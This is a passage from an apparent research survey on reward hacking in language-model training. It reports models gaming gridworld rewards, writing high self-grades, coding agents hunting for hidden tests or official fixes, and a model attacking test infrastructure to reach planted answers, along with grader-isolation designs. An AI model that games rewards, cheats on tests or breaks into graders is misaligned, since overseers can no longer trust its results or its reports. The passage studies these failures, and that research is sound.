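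Before training, all the models did badly on both visible reward and the hidden score. After training, the 7B and 14B models earned a visible reward of about 22 on Boat Race, with a hidden score near 0. On Absent Supervisor, the 14B model earned a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. The budget ran out before the 14B runs on these two environments had fully converged.

The researchers blame poor exploration. A language model can read the grid well enough to find a nearby source of reward immediately, and training reinforces that behaviour before the model has tried anything else. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this. Finer feedback on individual steps and a longer history did not help. A small bonus for varied output made no real difference, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent.

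Too little exploration cannot fully explain the behavior in Absent Supervisor. When no supervisor is present, the forbidden route earns more reward, so a model that had tried every route would still take it. Metoyer notes that this differs from the experiment with resettable needs, where the agents failed even though completing the task would have earned them more.

Training on Island Navigation produced behavior similar to Martin and colleagues' result about death and negative rewards. Each step gives a reward of −1, and entering the water ends the episode. The smaller models learned to head for the water, apparently because they misidentified it as the goal, and entering it early gave them a higher total reward than wandering about.

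### A written grade is not a belief

The reward in Africa and Ting's experiment depends only on the number the model writes, so it is not a belief-based reward, even though a self-grade is supposed to express what the model believes about its answer. A model could represent internally that its summary was poor and still write 1, much as Jayabahu's model represented the true bit while giving the rival a false one.

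To reward the belief itself, designers would have to read it from inside the model, perhaps with a probe. They would then be training the same network that holds the belief. If the probe's reading set the reward, training could change the internal numbers that the probe reads without improving the summaries.

In Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds, the environment computes the reward without using the model's beliefs. Neither study uses current-model evaluation, because REINFORCE and GRPO both make whatever the model did before a high reward more likely, regardless of where the reward came from. The self-grading experiment is therefore good evidence that a model trained on a number it can set will learn to set it high. Neither experiment tests whether a reward based on beliefs would prevent this.

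### Keeping the grader out of reach

Designers of coding tests try more directly to make the agent dualistic with respect to its reward. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software over many steps, the grader rebuilds each program from source code and runs it under an account that cannot write to the reward file or read the expected answers. The grader also stops all the agent's processes before computing the reward.

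An isolated grader can still reward the wrong thing. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find the answer, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix or the file system for hidden tests. Copying an answer does not alter the grader, so these searches are attempted specification gaming. Gui attributes them to earlier training in environments where such searches succeeded.

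A test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to tampering, because a model had to break into the testing infrastructure to reach the answer planted there. On very hard hacking problems, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services. It also found that, during training, Astra's written reasoning began to discuss how it would be graded, rewarded or monitored slightly more often.
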